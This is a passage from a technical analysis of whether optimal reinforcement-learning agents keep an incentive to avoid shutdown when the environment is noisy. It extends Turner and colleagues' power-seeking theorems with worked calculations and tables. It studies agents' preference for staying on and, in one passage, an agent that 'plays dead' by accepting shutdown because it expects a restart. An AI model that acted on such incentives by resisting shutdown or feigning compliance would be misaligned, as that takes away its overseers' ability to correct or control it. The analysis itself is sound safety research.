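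If the left room stays at 90 per cent but the right-hand rooms change to 89 and 88 per cent, no relabelling turns 0.90 into 0.89 or 0.88, so the theorem no longer applies, although an observer might need thousands of steps to notice the difference. Turner and colleagues left this kind of irregular noise to future work. Turner has since argued informally that environments with almost the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems, but that is a claim about continuity and needs its own proof.

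The argument can be extended to some of these cases by letting the copy be a mixture of D's members rather than a member itself. Both "≥" steps in the proof still hold, because a mixture of two policies is never better than the better of the two. For example, suppose one of the right-hand rooms is less noisy, and the agent reaches the spot it aims for 95 per cent of the time. The agent can imitate the left room by aiming for the wrong spot one time in 18, which lowers that frequency to exactly 0.90. This doesn't help when the right-hand rooms are noisier than the left one. It also never helps when the shutdown state is certain, because no mixture of uncertain results is certain.

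Noise that only delays the agent is also harmless under average reward. A robot whose wheels slip on one attempt in ten, but which can always try again, still reaches its destination with probability 1, and its long-run frequencies are exactly the same as those of a robot that never slips. Proposition 6.9 does not allow for such noise, because the discounted visit counts it uses include the delay.

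Even perfectly regular noise can break the proof for the choice between shutdown and staying on. Three outcomes with identical error rates are copies of one another, but none is a copy of a shutdown state with no errors.

### Slipping into shutdown

We can test whether the incentive disappears when the proof no longer applies by adding a simple kind of noise to the fork. If the agent chooses option i, it reaches outcome i with probability 1 − εᵢ and otherwise shuts down. The probabilities εᵢ can differ, as long as each is less than 1.

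An option with a positive slip probability εᵢ has long-run frequencies of 1 − εᵢ for outcome i and εᵢ for shutdown. If every option has a positive slip probability, no policy that stays on guarantees a single ending, so the symmetry condition fails, as it does in Pac-Man with a random ghost. It fails even if the slip probabilities are equal or as small as one in a million.

Under average reward, option i is worth (1 − εᵢ)rᵢ + εᵢd. The agent prefers it to shutdown when

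(1 − εᵢ)rᵢ + εᵢd > d, which simplifies to (1 − εᵢ)(rᵢ − d) > 0.

Since 1 − εᵢ is positive, this holds exactly when rᵢ > d, so the slip probability has no effect. The agent prefers to stay on if at least one outcome has a higher reward than shutdown, just as in the fork without noise. With independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, the probability of staying on is still exactly k/(k + 1).

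A slip does no harm in this comparison because it gives the agent only what it would have had by choosing shutdown. Similarly, if someone can have either a prize or a free lottery ticket that wins the same prize or a better one, the ticket is the better choice however small the chance of the better prize.

The original swap also still works. If d is greater than every rᵢ and we exchange the rewards of shutdown and outcome A, then A becomes better than shutdown and the new goal favours staying on. Every orbit splits the same way as before. The theorem requires an exact copy to guarantee that the swap succeeds, but here it succeeds without one.

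Noise can still change what the agent does after it has decided to stay on. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.5, outcome A is worth 0.9, and outcome B is worth 0.8. An attempt to reach A has a 0.5 chance of slipping into shutdown, while an attempt to reach B has a 0.1 chance. Trying for A then gives an average of 0.70 and trying for B gives 0.77, so the agent tries for B. Without noise, it would choose A.

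At discount rates below 1, the slip probability has a small effect on the decision to stay on, because the junction's own reward, j, also counts. If all the options have the same slip probability ε, the agent stays on when

(1 − γ)(j − d) + γ(1 − ε)(M − d) > 0,

where M is again the largest of the k rewards. A large ε shrinks the second term, so an unusually bad junction can tip the balance. The following table gives the results for three outcomes and uniform rewards, with the same measure of cost as in the fork without noise.

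| Slip probability (ε), with k = 3 | Probability of staying on, average reward | Probability of staying on, γ = 0.99 | Average one-off cost worth paying, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.748 | 24.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.747 | 22.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.745 | 12.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.727 | 2.5 |

Noise of this kind weakens the incentive to stay on without changing its direction much. Even when nine in ten attempts to stay on end in shutdown, almost as many goals favour trying as before. But agents with those goals would give up only a tenth as much for the chance, because the amount they would give up is proportional to 1 − ε.

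Other kinds of noise can remove the tendency itself. Suppose the agent has no control at the junction, and each of the k outcomes is equally likely. Staying on is then worth the average of k rewards, and with uniform rewards this is greater than d with probability one half, however large k is. The result also now differs between orbits. With three outcomes there are four lasting states, counting shutdown. If one is worth 1 and the others 0, staying on is better in three of the four arrangements, but if one is worth 0 and the others 1, shutdown is better in three of the four.

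The symmetry condition fails both for this agent and for the one that sometimes slips into shutdown, but only this agent has lost the tendency to stay on. The condition's failure in a noisy environment is therefore not evidence that the incentive to avoid shutdown has gone. Whether the incentive remains depends on where the noise sends the agent and how much control the agent still has.

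## Near-symmetry: what small noise changes and what it leaves

The symmetry theorems don't apply to an environment with small irregular noise, but agents in it might still behave almost as the theorems predict. Readers debated this in 2021 in the comments on *From single choice to successive choices*, a blog post that extends the theorems to chains of decisions. A commenter named Ofer objected to the summary that agents tend to choose whichever action leaves more "options", arguing that random environments almost never have the exact relabelling that the theorems require. In one example, action 1 leaves more options open, while action 2 causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746. If that exact probability appears nowhere after action 1, no suitable relabelling exists.

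Another participant answered with a passage from Turner's post of the same year, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, where Turner claims that environments that "almost" have the right symmetries should also "almost" obey the theorems. Ofer replied that the passage didn't address randomness.

A small random change to a symmetric environment leaves it almost symmetric, so Turner's claim would cover that case. It wouldn't cover Ofer's example, because a 75 per cent chance of death is not a small change, but we can work out a version of that example directly. Suppose action 1 leads to the junction of the shutdown fork, and action 2 leads to shutdown with probability q and otherwise to the same junction. Under average reward, action 1 is worth M, the best of the k outcomes, and action 2 is worth qd + (1 − q)M. Action 1 is better whenever M > d, which holds for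 k/(k + 1) of goals whether q is 0.7515746 or any other positive number. Ofer is right that the theorem doesn't apply to this version, but the preference for staying alive is as common as before.

Turner supports the claim with a continuity argument. A quantity is Lipschitz continuous if it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in whatever it depends on. Turner suggests that when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, optimality probability should be Lipschitz continuous in the available state visit distributions, "in some appropriate sense". An action that is very likely to be optimal would then remain so after a small change, "and so most of the orbits still have to agree". He calls this a quick sketch and gives no constant or proof. Turner and colleagues had proved that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in the discount rate, but that result covers changes in the agent's patience,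 not changes to the environment.

In 2023 Turner added a note to the post saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. Two mathematical questions remain: whether small noise changes the optimality probability of staying on only slightly, and whether staying on is still favored in most orbits.

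An example from Turner's dissertation illustrates continuity. An agent that looks only one step ahead has three actions. The first leads to state A, the second to state C, and the third to B or C with equal probability. Turner remarks that with uniform rewards, the first action is more likely to be optimal than either of the others. To vary the noise, suppose the third action leads to C with probability δ and to B otherwise. The first action is then optimal with probability 1/3 + δ/6, the second with probability 1/3, and the third with probability 1/3 − δ/6. At Turner's δ = 1/2, these probabilities are 5/12, 1/3 and 1/4. At δ = 0.01, they all lie within 0.002 of one third. These formulas, like the bounds and examples below, are calculations and not published findings.

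### How far the values can move

We can prove a bound that holds in every MDP, with or without symmetry. Let τ (tau) be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the old and new transition probabilities. This means the noise changes the probability of any set of next states by at most τ. For example, if a robot's action goes wrong one time in a thousand, τ is at most 0.001.

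The value of an action is the discounted reward the agent collects if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the noise changes the value of any action in any state. The noise can change an action's value in two ways.

1. The noise changes where the agent goes next. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1 − γ), so moving τ of probability from one state to another changes the expected value of the next state by at most τ/(1 − γ).
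2. The noise also changes what each next state is worth. A state is worth its own reward plus whatever its best action brings, so its value changes by at most Δ.

Both effects begin one step later, so the agent weights them by γ. This gives

Δ ≤ γ(τ/(1 − γ) + Δ), and therefore Δ ≤ γτ/(1 − γ)².

For a given goal, the margin is the difference in value between the best action and its rival. In the fork, it equals the largest one-off loss of reward the agent would accept to take the best action instead of the other. The noise might raise the value of one action and lower that of the other, so it can change the margin by up to twice the bound, 2γτ/(1 − γ)². If a goal's margin is larger than this, the noise, however irregular, can't change which action is best.

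The bound can be too loose to be useful when the agent is patient. The next table applies it to the fork with three outcomes, uniform rewards and τ = 0.001. No margin in the fork exceeds γ/(1 − γ), so a bound above that value gives no information.

| Discount rate (γ) | Margin that protects a goal | Largest possible margin | Probability of staying on without noise | Lowest probability that the bound allows |
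|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.725 | 0.705 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 99 | 0.748 | 0.548 |
| 0.999 | 1,998 | 999 | 0.750 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees that an agent's preference will survive an error rate of one in a thousand only if the agent is willing to give up at least 19.8 units of reward. The average at this fork was 24.5 units, so for many goals the bound doesn't show whether the preference survives. The bound gives no information once τ reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 for this agent.

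Some noise does almost as much harm as the bound on a single action's value allows. Suppose an outcome gives a reward of 1 at every step, but at each step the agent has a 0.001 chance of falling permanently into a state with no reward. At γ = 0.99, the outcome's value is about 91 instead of 100, a loss of 9 when the bound allows 9.9. The loss is this large because the agent has roughly a one in ten chance of falling into that state within its effective horizon of 100 steps.

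If noise with the same error rate acts only once, when the agent leaves the junction, it changes the value of staying on by at most γ²τ/(1 − γ), about 0.1 units, and doesn't affect shutdown. The protective margin is then about 200 times smaller than the general bound. So we can't infer much from the error rate per step without knowing how often the noise acts and how long its effects last.

At γ = 1 the general bound is infinite. Under average reward, the agent that can fall into a worthless state ends up there with a long-run frequency of 1, even if the chance of falling is one in a billion per step. A tiny change in the transition probabilities can therefore completely change the long-run frequencies. Turner's sketch avoids this difficulty because it assumes a small change in the visit distributions.

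On that assumption, we can prove his continuity claim for the fork. Suppose shutdown is still permanent, an agent that stays on never enters it, and the noise changes the long-run frequencies of each policy by at most η (eta), again in total variation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best average reward the agent can get by staying on then changes by at most η. Whether staying on is optimal changes only if the shutdown reward d lies between the old best average and the new one. Since d is uniform and independent of the other rewards, this happens with probability at most η. The optimality probability of staying on therefore changes by at most η, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

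Whether a small τ gives a small η depends on the environment. For example, η is not small if the noise lets an agent leave a shutdown state that was previously permanent.

Margins also determine how much an agent's own mistakes matter. Turner notes in *The More Power At Stake* that he can relax the assumption of perfect optimality, but that the permitted error may be extremely small. An agent that never accepts a loss of more than x can choose the wrong action only for goals with margins of x or less. For a patient agent with uniform rewards, most margins are large. But a goal that barely distinguishes shutdown from the best alternative has a tiny margin, so a result that covers every goal can allow very little error.

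### Slips from one outcome to another

Slips into shutdown did not change the share of goals that favour staying on, but a slip into a different outcome can leave the agent worse off than shutdown would. Suppose an agent that aims for one of the k outcomes reaches it with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise lands in one of the other k − 1 outcomes, all equally likely. The outcomes still last forever.

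As long as ε is below (k − 1)/k, the agent does best to aim for the outcome with the highest reward, M. Staying on is then worth (1 − ε)M plus ε times the average of the other rewards. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, those other rewards are spread evenly between 0 and M once we know M, so they average M/2. As in the fork without noise, M averages k/(k + 1), and the probability of staying on equals the average worth of staying on. Under average reward this gives

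probability of staying on = k/(k + 1) × (1 − ε/2).

For k = 3 and ε = 0.1 this is 0.7125, compared with 0.75 without noise. At ε = 2/3 the agent reaches each of the three outcomes equally often, whichever one it aims for, and the formula gives 0.5. This matches the earlier result for an agent with no control at the junction.

| Slip probability (ε) | Probability of staying on, k = 3 | Probability of staying on, k = 99 | Average one-off cost worth paying, k = 3, γ = 0.99 |
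|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.990 | 24.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 24.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.713 | 0.941 | 20.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.743 | 6.1 |
| 2/3 | 0.500 | 0.660 | 0 |

As noise increases, the strength of the incentive falls faster than the share of goals that produce it. At ε = 0.1, the share is 5 per cent lower than without noise, while the average sacrifice worth making is 15 per cent lower. Both fall gradually, with no sudden drop when the symmetry breaks.

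These slips follow the same pattern for every outcome, but the result hardly depends on that. If the slip probabilities differ and none exceeds ε, the agent can still aim for the best outcome, and the formula gives a lower limit. In the report's opening example of irregular noise, an agent aiming for one of three outcomes spent 99.2, 98.7 or 99.0 per cent of its time there, depending on the outcome. If it divides the rest of its time evenly between the other two outcomes, the probability of staying on is about 0.746. If it spends the rest in a worthless state, the probability is still at least 0.74. No relabelling of the outcomes can make the percentages match, but the noise changes whether staying on is best for fewer than one goal in a hundred.

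Noise of this kind limits the effect of having more outcomes. In *The More Power At Stake*, Turner gives an informal scaling law for the case without noise. If the larger set of futures contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every goal's permutations. He infers that in a world with trillions of things to do while alive, survival is optimal for nearly all of them. When slips land on a random outcome, however, the probability of staying on can't rise above 1 − ε/2 under uniform rewards, however large k is. With 9,999 outcomes and no noise, one goal in 10,000 favours shutdown. With a slip probability of 0.01, about 51 in 10,000 do. Nearly all goals still favour staying on, but noise now accounts for almost all the exceptions.

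### An orbit that reverses

A claim about every orbit is much more fragile. Consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 to every state except one, which gets 0. A machine whose only concern is to prevent one particular accident has a goal like this. The zero can go to shutdown or to any of the k outcomes, so there are k + 1 arrangements over the lasting states. (Two more arrangements give the zero to the start state or the junction, and under average reward these leave the agent indifferent.)

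If shutdown is worth 0, the agent should stay on. If one of the outcomes of staying on is worth 0 instead, then without noise the agent is indifferent, because shutdown and the remaining outcomes are all worth 1. One arrangement therefore strictly favours staying on and none strictly favours shutdown, which satisfies Turner and colleagues' definition of "most".

Any slip probability ε above zero makes the previously indifferent agents prefer shutdown. If they stay on and aim for a good outcome, they now have an ε/(k − 1) chance of landing in the bad one, while shutting down carries no risk. Without noise, staying on was strictly better for one of the k + 1 arrangements in this orbit, and shutdown was strictly better for none. Shutdown is now strictly better for the other k, by ε/(k − 1) per step, however small ε is. Turner's scaling law fails as well, since staying on is now optimal for only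 one arrangement.

When noise causes slips between outcomes, the theorem's conclusion fails along with its proof. The theorem makes a claim about every orbit, so a single reversed orbit is a counterexample, and even small noise can produce one.

The reversal concerns agents that are nearly indifferent to the choice. When k = 99, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent in 99 of the arrangements would give up about 0.01 units of reward to be switched off, while the agent in the remaining one would give up 99 units to stay on. Offering the 99 agents a reward of 0.02 units for staying on would reverse the count again.

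This does not require exact ties. Suppose there are three outcomes, the slip probability is 0.1, and a goal gives rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 to the four lasting states in some order. Each row of the table below covers six of the 24 arrangements.

| Reward of shutdown | Best average from staying on, no noise | Best average from staying on, ε = 0.1 | Best action without noise | Best action with noise |
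|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9400 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.9490 | Stay on | Shut down |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.9495 | Stay on | Shut down |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9985 | Stay on | Stay on |

The noise changes the count from 18–6 in favor of staying on to 18–6 in favor of shutdown. Goals like this exist for every positive slip probability, but the smaller the noise, the closer together their top three rewards must be.

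Noise doesn't reverse the agent's preference under the opposite kind of goal, where one lasting state has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The agent stays on whenever it can reach the rewarded state by doing so, because some chance of reaching it is better than none. The split between goals that favor staying on and goals that favor shutting down remains k to 1 for any ε below 1. Slips make staying on less attractive when almost every state already satisfies the goal, because the agent gains little by choosing and could lose reward by mistake.

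### How many goals lie in such orbits

Turner's sketch ends with the claim that staying on must still have a majority in most orbits. To test this, we need the share of goals whose orbits no longer have that majority. Let p be the optimality probability of staying on, under a distribution that makes every arrangement of the same rewards equally likely and gives ties zero probability. The share of a goal's orbit that favours shutdown then averages 1 − p over all goals.

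A quantity that is never negative and has average m can be c or more in at most a share m/c of cases (Markov's inequality). Here the quantity is the share of an orbit's members that favour shutdown, and its average is 1 − p. It is at least 1/2 in any orbit without a majority for staying on, so the share of goals in such orbits is at most 2(1 − p). For k = 99 and ε = 0.01, p is 0.985 and the limit is about 3 per cent.

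This argument depends on the noise only through p, so it applies to any environment for which someone can calculate or estimate p. However, it is useful only when p is close to 1. With k = 3 and ε = 0.1, it allows up to 57.5 per cent of goals to lie in orbits without a majority. Even without noise, it allows up to 50 per cent when k = 3, although every orbit without ties has a three-quarters majority in that case.

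We can find a tighter limit for slips between outcomes, because these slips never turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. At least 1/(k + 1) of every orbit without ties favours shutdown both before and after the noise, so we can apply Markov's inequality to the excess over that share. The average excess is kε/(2(k + 1)), and an orbit loses its majority for staying on only if its excess is at least 1/2 − 1/(k + 1). Dividing the average by this threshold limits the share of orbits that lose their majority to kε/(k − 1), which, unlike the general limit, goes to zero with the noise. The limit is about 1 per cent for k = 99 and ε = 0.01, and 15 per cent for k = 3 and ε = 0.1.

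With three outcomes and uniform rewards, we can also calculate the shares exactly. Call the four lasting rewards a, b, c and z, from highest to lowest. The agent always shuts down if shutdown has the reward a, and always stays on if shutdown has the reward z, so the noise matters only for b and c. When shutdown has the reward c, the agent now shuts down if

c > (1 − ε)a + ε(b + z)/2.

If this holds, the agent also shuts down when shutdown has the reward b, and the orbit reverses to favor shutdown three to one. With uniformly distributed rewards, this happens with probability ε²/(4 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, the orbits divide as follows.

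| Share of the orbit that favours staying on | Share of goals in such orbits |
|---|---|
| 3/4, as without noise | 85.3% |
| 1/2 | 14.5% |
| 1/4 | 0.26% |

Weighting the three fractions by these shares gives 0.7125, which matches the optimality probability found above. Orbits that split evenly still satisfy the definition, because an even split counts as "most", so only about one goal in 380 lies in an orbit that violates it. This share shrinks with the square of the slip probability, and at ε = 0.01 it is about one in 40,000. Turner's conclusion that most orbits still agree is therefore correct for this noise and these rewards, but the claim about every orbit is false.

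It depends on the rewards being continuous. Turner's dissertation gives a small noise-free example in which optimality probabilities change when the rewards can only be 0 or 1, because ties become common. In the fork, such ties also remove the continuity. Suppose each of the four lasting states has a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, as it might for a goal that the agent either achieves or doesn't.

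| Verdict under average reward, k = 3 | Without noise | With any slip probability between 0 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on is strictly better | 7/16 | 7/16 |
| Shutdown is strictly better | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| The agent is indifferent | 8/16 | 2/16 |

In this count, an arbitrarily small amount of noise removes the entire advantage of staying on. Turner's argument therefore needs its restriction to uniform rewards, or some other assumption about the distribution in its place. Someone who expects agents to have pass-or-fail goals can't assume that small noise changes only a few verdicts.

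These preferences still differ greatly in strength. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, an agent would give up at least 97 units of reward to stay on if shutdown has reward 0 and at least one other outcome has reward 1. If shutdown and at least one other outcome both have reward 1, an agent would give up less than 2 units to be switched off.

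## When death is reversible or certain to come

In the shutdown fork so far, shutdown has been permanent, and an agent that got safely past the junction has run forever. Real machines break down, and operators often switch them back on. We can add either possibility to the fork with a small probability, h. In the first version, a running agent dies with probability h at each step and stays in the shutdown state permanently. In the second, running agents never die, but someone restarts a shut-down agent with probability h at each step, and it goes straight to its best outcome. The death or restart takes 1/h steps on average.

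Both kinds of noise change which states an agent can reach, however small h is. Under average reward, they remove the preference for staying on. At any discount rate below 1, they weaken that preference but leave its direction almost unchanged. The formulas and figures for the fork below are calculations, not published findings.

### Why the two actions tie

A running agent that can die at every step will eventually die, and the rewards it gets before then don't affect its average reward. Both actions therefore have an average reward of d, the reward of the shutdown state. If restarts are possible instead, every agent ends up running, so both actions have an average reward of M, the reward of the best outcome.

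Each action is then optimal for every goal. As soon as h is positive, the optimality probability jumps from 1/(k + 1) to 1 for shutdown and from k/(k + 1) to 1 for staying on.

The theorems still hold in these cases, but they no longer imply that agents avoid shutdown. When death is certain, the agent has only one possible list of long-run frequencies, with a 1 for shutdown and a 0 for everything else, so Theorem 6.13 can only compare that list with itself. When restarts are possible, most goals still make any particular outcome a bad place to end up, but agents no longer end up in shutdown. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents avoid shutdown because it cuts off every other ending, whereas here it only delays the other endings.

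This matters for one of their broader conclusions, that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them when physically able to. If every machine eventually breaks down for good, and the goal doesn't distinguish a breakdown from a shutdown, such an agent would have no reason to resist deactivation.

The tie in the restart version depends on which state the agent restarts in. Suppose it returns to the start state, with reward s, and faces the same choice again. An agent that always shuts down then spends nearly all its time off and gets an average reward of (d + hs)/(1 + h), while one that always stays on gets M. For d = s = 0.5 and M = 1, always staying on averages 1 and always shutting down averages 0.5. But an agent that shuts down once and stays on ever after does not lower its long-run average reward, so it could "play dead", accepting shutdown because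 it expects a restart.

### The comparison with discounting

Let A be the value of being in the best outcome minus the value of being shut down. In the version with death, a running agent gains M − d over a shut-down one in the current step. At the next step it has either died, in which case the two are in the same position, or survived, in which case the difference is A again. So

A = (M − d) + γ(1 − h)A.

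In the version with restarts, the shut-down agent either catches up with the running one, which happens with probability h, or stays behind by A. This gives the same equation, and in both cases

A = (M − d)/(1 − γ + γh).

The denominator is always positive, so A is positive exactly when M is greater than d. The size of A depends heavily on h. With γ = 0.999 and M − d = 0.5, the advantage of running is 500 units without noise and about 45 with h = 0.01. The agent still gains 0.5 per step, but over an effective 91 steps instead of 1,000.

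In both versions the noise has exactly the same effect on this choice as greater impatience. If we include the junction and its reward j, and let a running agent die there too, the agent stays on when

(1 − γ′)j + γ′M > d, where γ′ = γ(1 − h).

This is the condition for the original fork with γ′ in place of γ. The next table again shows the largest one-off loss worth accepting at the start, averaged over goals, for three outcomes, uniform rewards and γ = 0.999.

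| Chance of death or restart per step (h) | Probability that staying on is best, γ = 0.999 | Average one-off cost worth paying, γ = 0.999 | Probability that staying on is strictly better, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 249.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 0.750 | 226.8 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.750 | 124.7 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.747 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 2.2 | 0 |

Even at h = 0.1, when a running agent lasts about ten steps, nearly as many goals favour staying on as before, but they favour it much less strongly.

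The incentive to stay alive can remain even when the risk of death differs between outcomes. If outcome i has its own chance of death hᵢ, being in it is worth (rᵢ − d)/(1 − γ + γhᵢ) more than being off, which is positive whenever rᵢ is greater than d. As with slips into shutdown, unequal risks can still change which outcome the agent chooses. Suppose d = 0.5 and γ = 0.999. An outcome worth 0.9 with a 0.05 chance of death per step has an advantage of about 7.9 over shutdown, while one worth 0.8 with a 0.001 chance has an advantage of about 150, so the agent accepts 0.1 less reward per step to live longer.

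### The horizon and the waiting time

To compare discounted and average reward on the same scale, multiply A by 1 − γ, which turns a total into an average per step. Without noise the result is M − d at every discount rate. With noise, it is M − d times the fraction

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γh).

| Average wait for death or restart (1/h) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
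| 100 steps | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

The fraction is close to 1 when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is much shorter than the average wait, about one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when the horizon is much longer. Suppose a machine takes one step per second and has a constant risk of permanent breakdown, with an average wait of one year. The risk lowers its advantage from staying on by less than 0.3 per cent with a horizon of a day, and by about 91 per cent with a horizon of ten years.

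The result depends on which limit we take first. The fraction goes to 1 if h goes to 0 at a fixed γ, but it goes to 0 if γ goes to 1 at any fixed h above 0. If we take both limits together, keeping h = c(1 − γ), the fraction goes to 1/(1 + c), which can be anything between 0 and 1 depending on c. Average reward takes γ to its limit first, so under that criterion the fraction is 0 for any breakdown rate above zero.

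In absolute terms, a more patient agent cares more about staying on. With M − d = 0.5 and h = 0.01, A is 25.1 units at γ = 0.99, 45.5 at γ = 0.999 and 49.5 at γ = 0.9999. It approaches a limit of (M − d)/h = 50, which is the gain per step, M − d, times the average wait, 1/h. Because this amount is finite, it adds nothing to the long-run average reward.

Turner and colleagues' continuity result for POWER doesn't prevent the jump, because its limit on how fast POWER changes with γ can differ between environments. With three outcomes and uniform rewards, the junction's POWER exceeds shutdown's by 1/4 when there is no noise. If noise adds a chance h of death at every step, the difference is zero at γ = 1. Just below γ = 1, it changes about 1/(4h) times as fast as γ does, or about 250,000 times as fast when h is one in a million.

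### Blackwell optimality

In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, the mathematician David Blackwell (1962) proposed a stricter criterion that breaks these ties. He treated the undiscounted problem as a limit of the discounted one. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate from some point up to, but not including, 1. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, but the reverse is not true. In the fork with death, shutting down maximises average reward for every goal, but it is Blackwell-optimal for only about one goal in four when k = 3.

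Such a policy exists in every finite MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the main steps of a proof:

1. For a fixed policy and starting state, the discounted value is one polynomial in γ divided by another, because it solves a set of linear equations.
2. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so it is either zero at every γ or zero at only finitely many.
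3. A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, so there is a last discount rate below 1 at which any two policies change places. A policy that is optimal above that rate remains optimal all the way up.

They also prove that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor", a threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. For example, suppose the fork has d = 0.5, M = 0.6 and no reward at the junction. The agent stays on at every γ above 0.833 without noise, and above 0.926 with h = 0.1. With h = 0.2 it shuts down at any γ, because an agent that stays on dies too early, on average, to make up for the reward it misses at the junction.

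In general the Blackwell-optimal agent stays on when hj + (1 − h)M > d. With uniform rewards, this happens with probability

h/2 + (1 − h)k/(k + 1).

For k = 3 that equals 0.75 − h/4, so a small h has only a small effect, and the jump has gone.

Expanding a policy's value shows what average reward leaves out. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) expands the discounted value per step into the average reward, plus (1 − γ) times a quantity called the bias, plus smaller terms. The bias measures what the policy gains or loses before it settles into its long-run pattern. In the fork, being in the best outcome and being off have the same average reward, but their biases differ by (M − d)/h, so the agent's reason to stay on comes entirely from the bias term.

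Turner and colleagues use both criteria. Their general definition of optimality probability at γ = 1 takes the limit of the sets of discounted-optimal policies, which amounts to Blackwell's criterion. Theorem 6.13 and its corollary use average reward, and they leave the connection between average reward and discount rates near 1 to future work. In the fork with death, a small h and k = 3, shutdown has an optimality probability of about 1/4 under Blackwell's criterion and exactly 1 under average reward.

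Rounding in a computer can remove the preference in the same way. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that if γ is set too close to 1, a calculation with limited precision may find only the average reward or the bias. With d = 0.5, M = 1, h = 0.01 and γ = 1 − 10⁻¹², each action is worth about 500 billion units and the difference between them is about 50, so a program accurate to nine digits would report a tie.

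### Singular perturbations

Mathematicians have studied this kind of jump since the 1960s. They call a small change to a Markov chain regular if its long-run effect disappears as the change shrinks, and singular if it doesn't. In *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv illustrate singular changes with an example from Paul Schweitzer. His chain has two states and moves from either one to the other with probability ε/2 at each step. For every positive ε, the chain spends half its time in each state in the long run, wherever it starts. At ε = 0, it never leaves its starting state. The matrix of long-run frequencies has rank 1 when ε is positive and rank 2 when ε is 0, so it can't change continuously as ε reaches 0.

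Schweitzer's chain is the fork with both kinds of noise at once. If one state is the agent's best outcome and the other is shutdown, the agent shuts down and restarts equally often. Its first choice then doesn't affect its average reward. At a discount rate γ below 1, the advantage of starting in the best outcome is (M − d)/(1 − γ + γε), by the same argument as before.

The limit from discounted to average reward is also singular. Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv note that a matrix used to compute discounted values loses rank at γ = 1. A conjecture by Eitan Altman, proved in the 2016 paper on linear programs, places the discounted and average formulations within the general theory of singular perturbations. The fork therefore combines two singular limits, one in h and one in γ, which is why their order matters.

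*Optimal control of Markov chains admitting strong and weak interactions* (Quadrat and Delebecque, 1981) is an early treatment of controlled systems in which states interact often within a group and rarely across groups. *Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems* (Abbad and Filar, 1991) mentions hydroelectric dams and networks of queues in computer systems as applications. It describes the groups as nearly independent parts connected only by infrequent interference from a central controller. An operator who occasionally switches a machine off or on fits this description well.

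They start with n separate groups of states, in each of which the system keeps returning to every state whatever the policy. Changes of size ε join the groups into m larger clusters, and changes of size ε² join the clusters into one system. They then state, building on Delebecque's work, that for every stationary policy π the matrix of long-run frequencies has a limit as ε goes to 0:

lim P*(ε, π) = E₁E₂ C*(π) M₂(π) M₁(π).

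The matrices E₁ and E₂ only record the group each state belongs to and the cluster each group belongs to. C* gives the long-run share of each cluster, M₂ the share of each group within its cluster, and M₁ the share of each state within its group. A state's long-run frequency is therefore the product of these three shares.

For example, suppose a machine has two running modes, A and B, and an off state. It switches from A to B with probability ε and from B to A with probability 3ε. It also turns off with probability ε² in either mode and restarts in A with probability 2ε². As ε approaches 0, the long-run share of time it is on approaches 2/3, and it spends 3/4 of that time in A, so the shares of A, B and off are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 wherever it starts. At ε = 0, it would stay in its first state. The long-run shares depend on the relative sizes of the rare probabilities, and their absolute size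 affects only how long the machine takes to reach those shares.

*Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Filar, 1999) gives algorithms for finding a "uniformly optimal" control, one that is optimal for every sufficiently small perturbation ε. Blackwell's criterion similarly requires a policy to be optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Uniform optimality doesn't separate the two actions in the fork under average reward, because they tie for every positive h and so are both uniformly optimal. To keep the preference, we have to compare the actions at discount rates below 1.

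Discounting is also the safer way to compare staying on with shutting down when h, the restart probability per step, is an estimate. A machine with h = 0.003 would stay off for 1,000 steps about one time in twenty, so a record of that length can't show that shutdown is permanent. Under average reward, the comparison depends entirely on whether h is exactly zero. With discounting at γ = 0.99, raising h from 0 to 0.003 reduces the advantage of staying on by about 23 per cent but doesn't change its sign.

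### Accidents that are worse than shutdown

All these calculations assume that accidental death and deliberate shutdown are equally good by the agent's goal. They may not be. A delivery robot that stops in its garage leaves the world in a different state from one that breaks down in the middle of a road. Suppose an accident leads to a separate permanent state with reward x. If we leave out the junction, the value of staying on per step is

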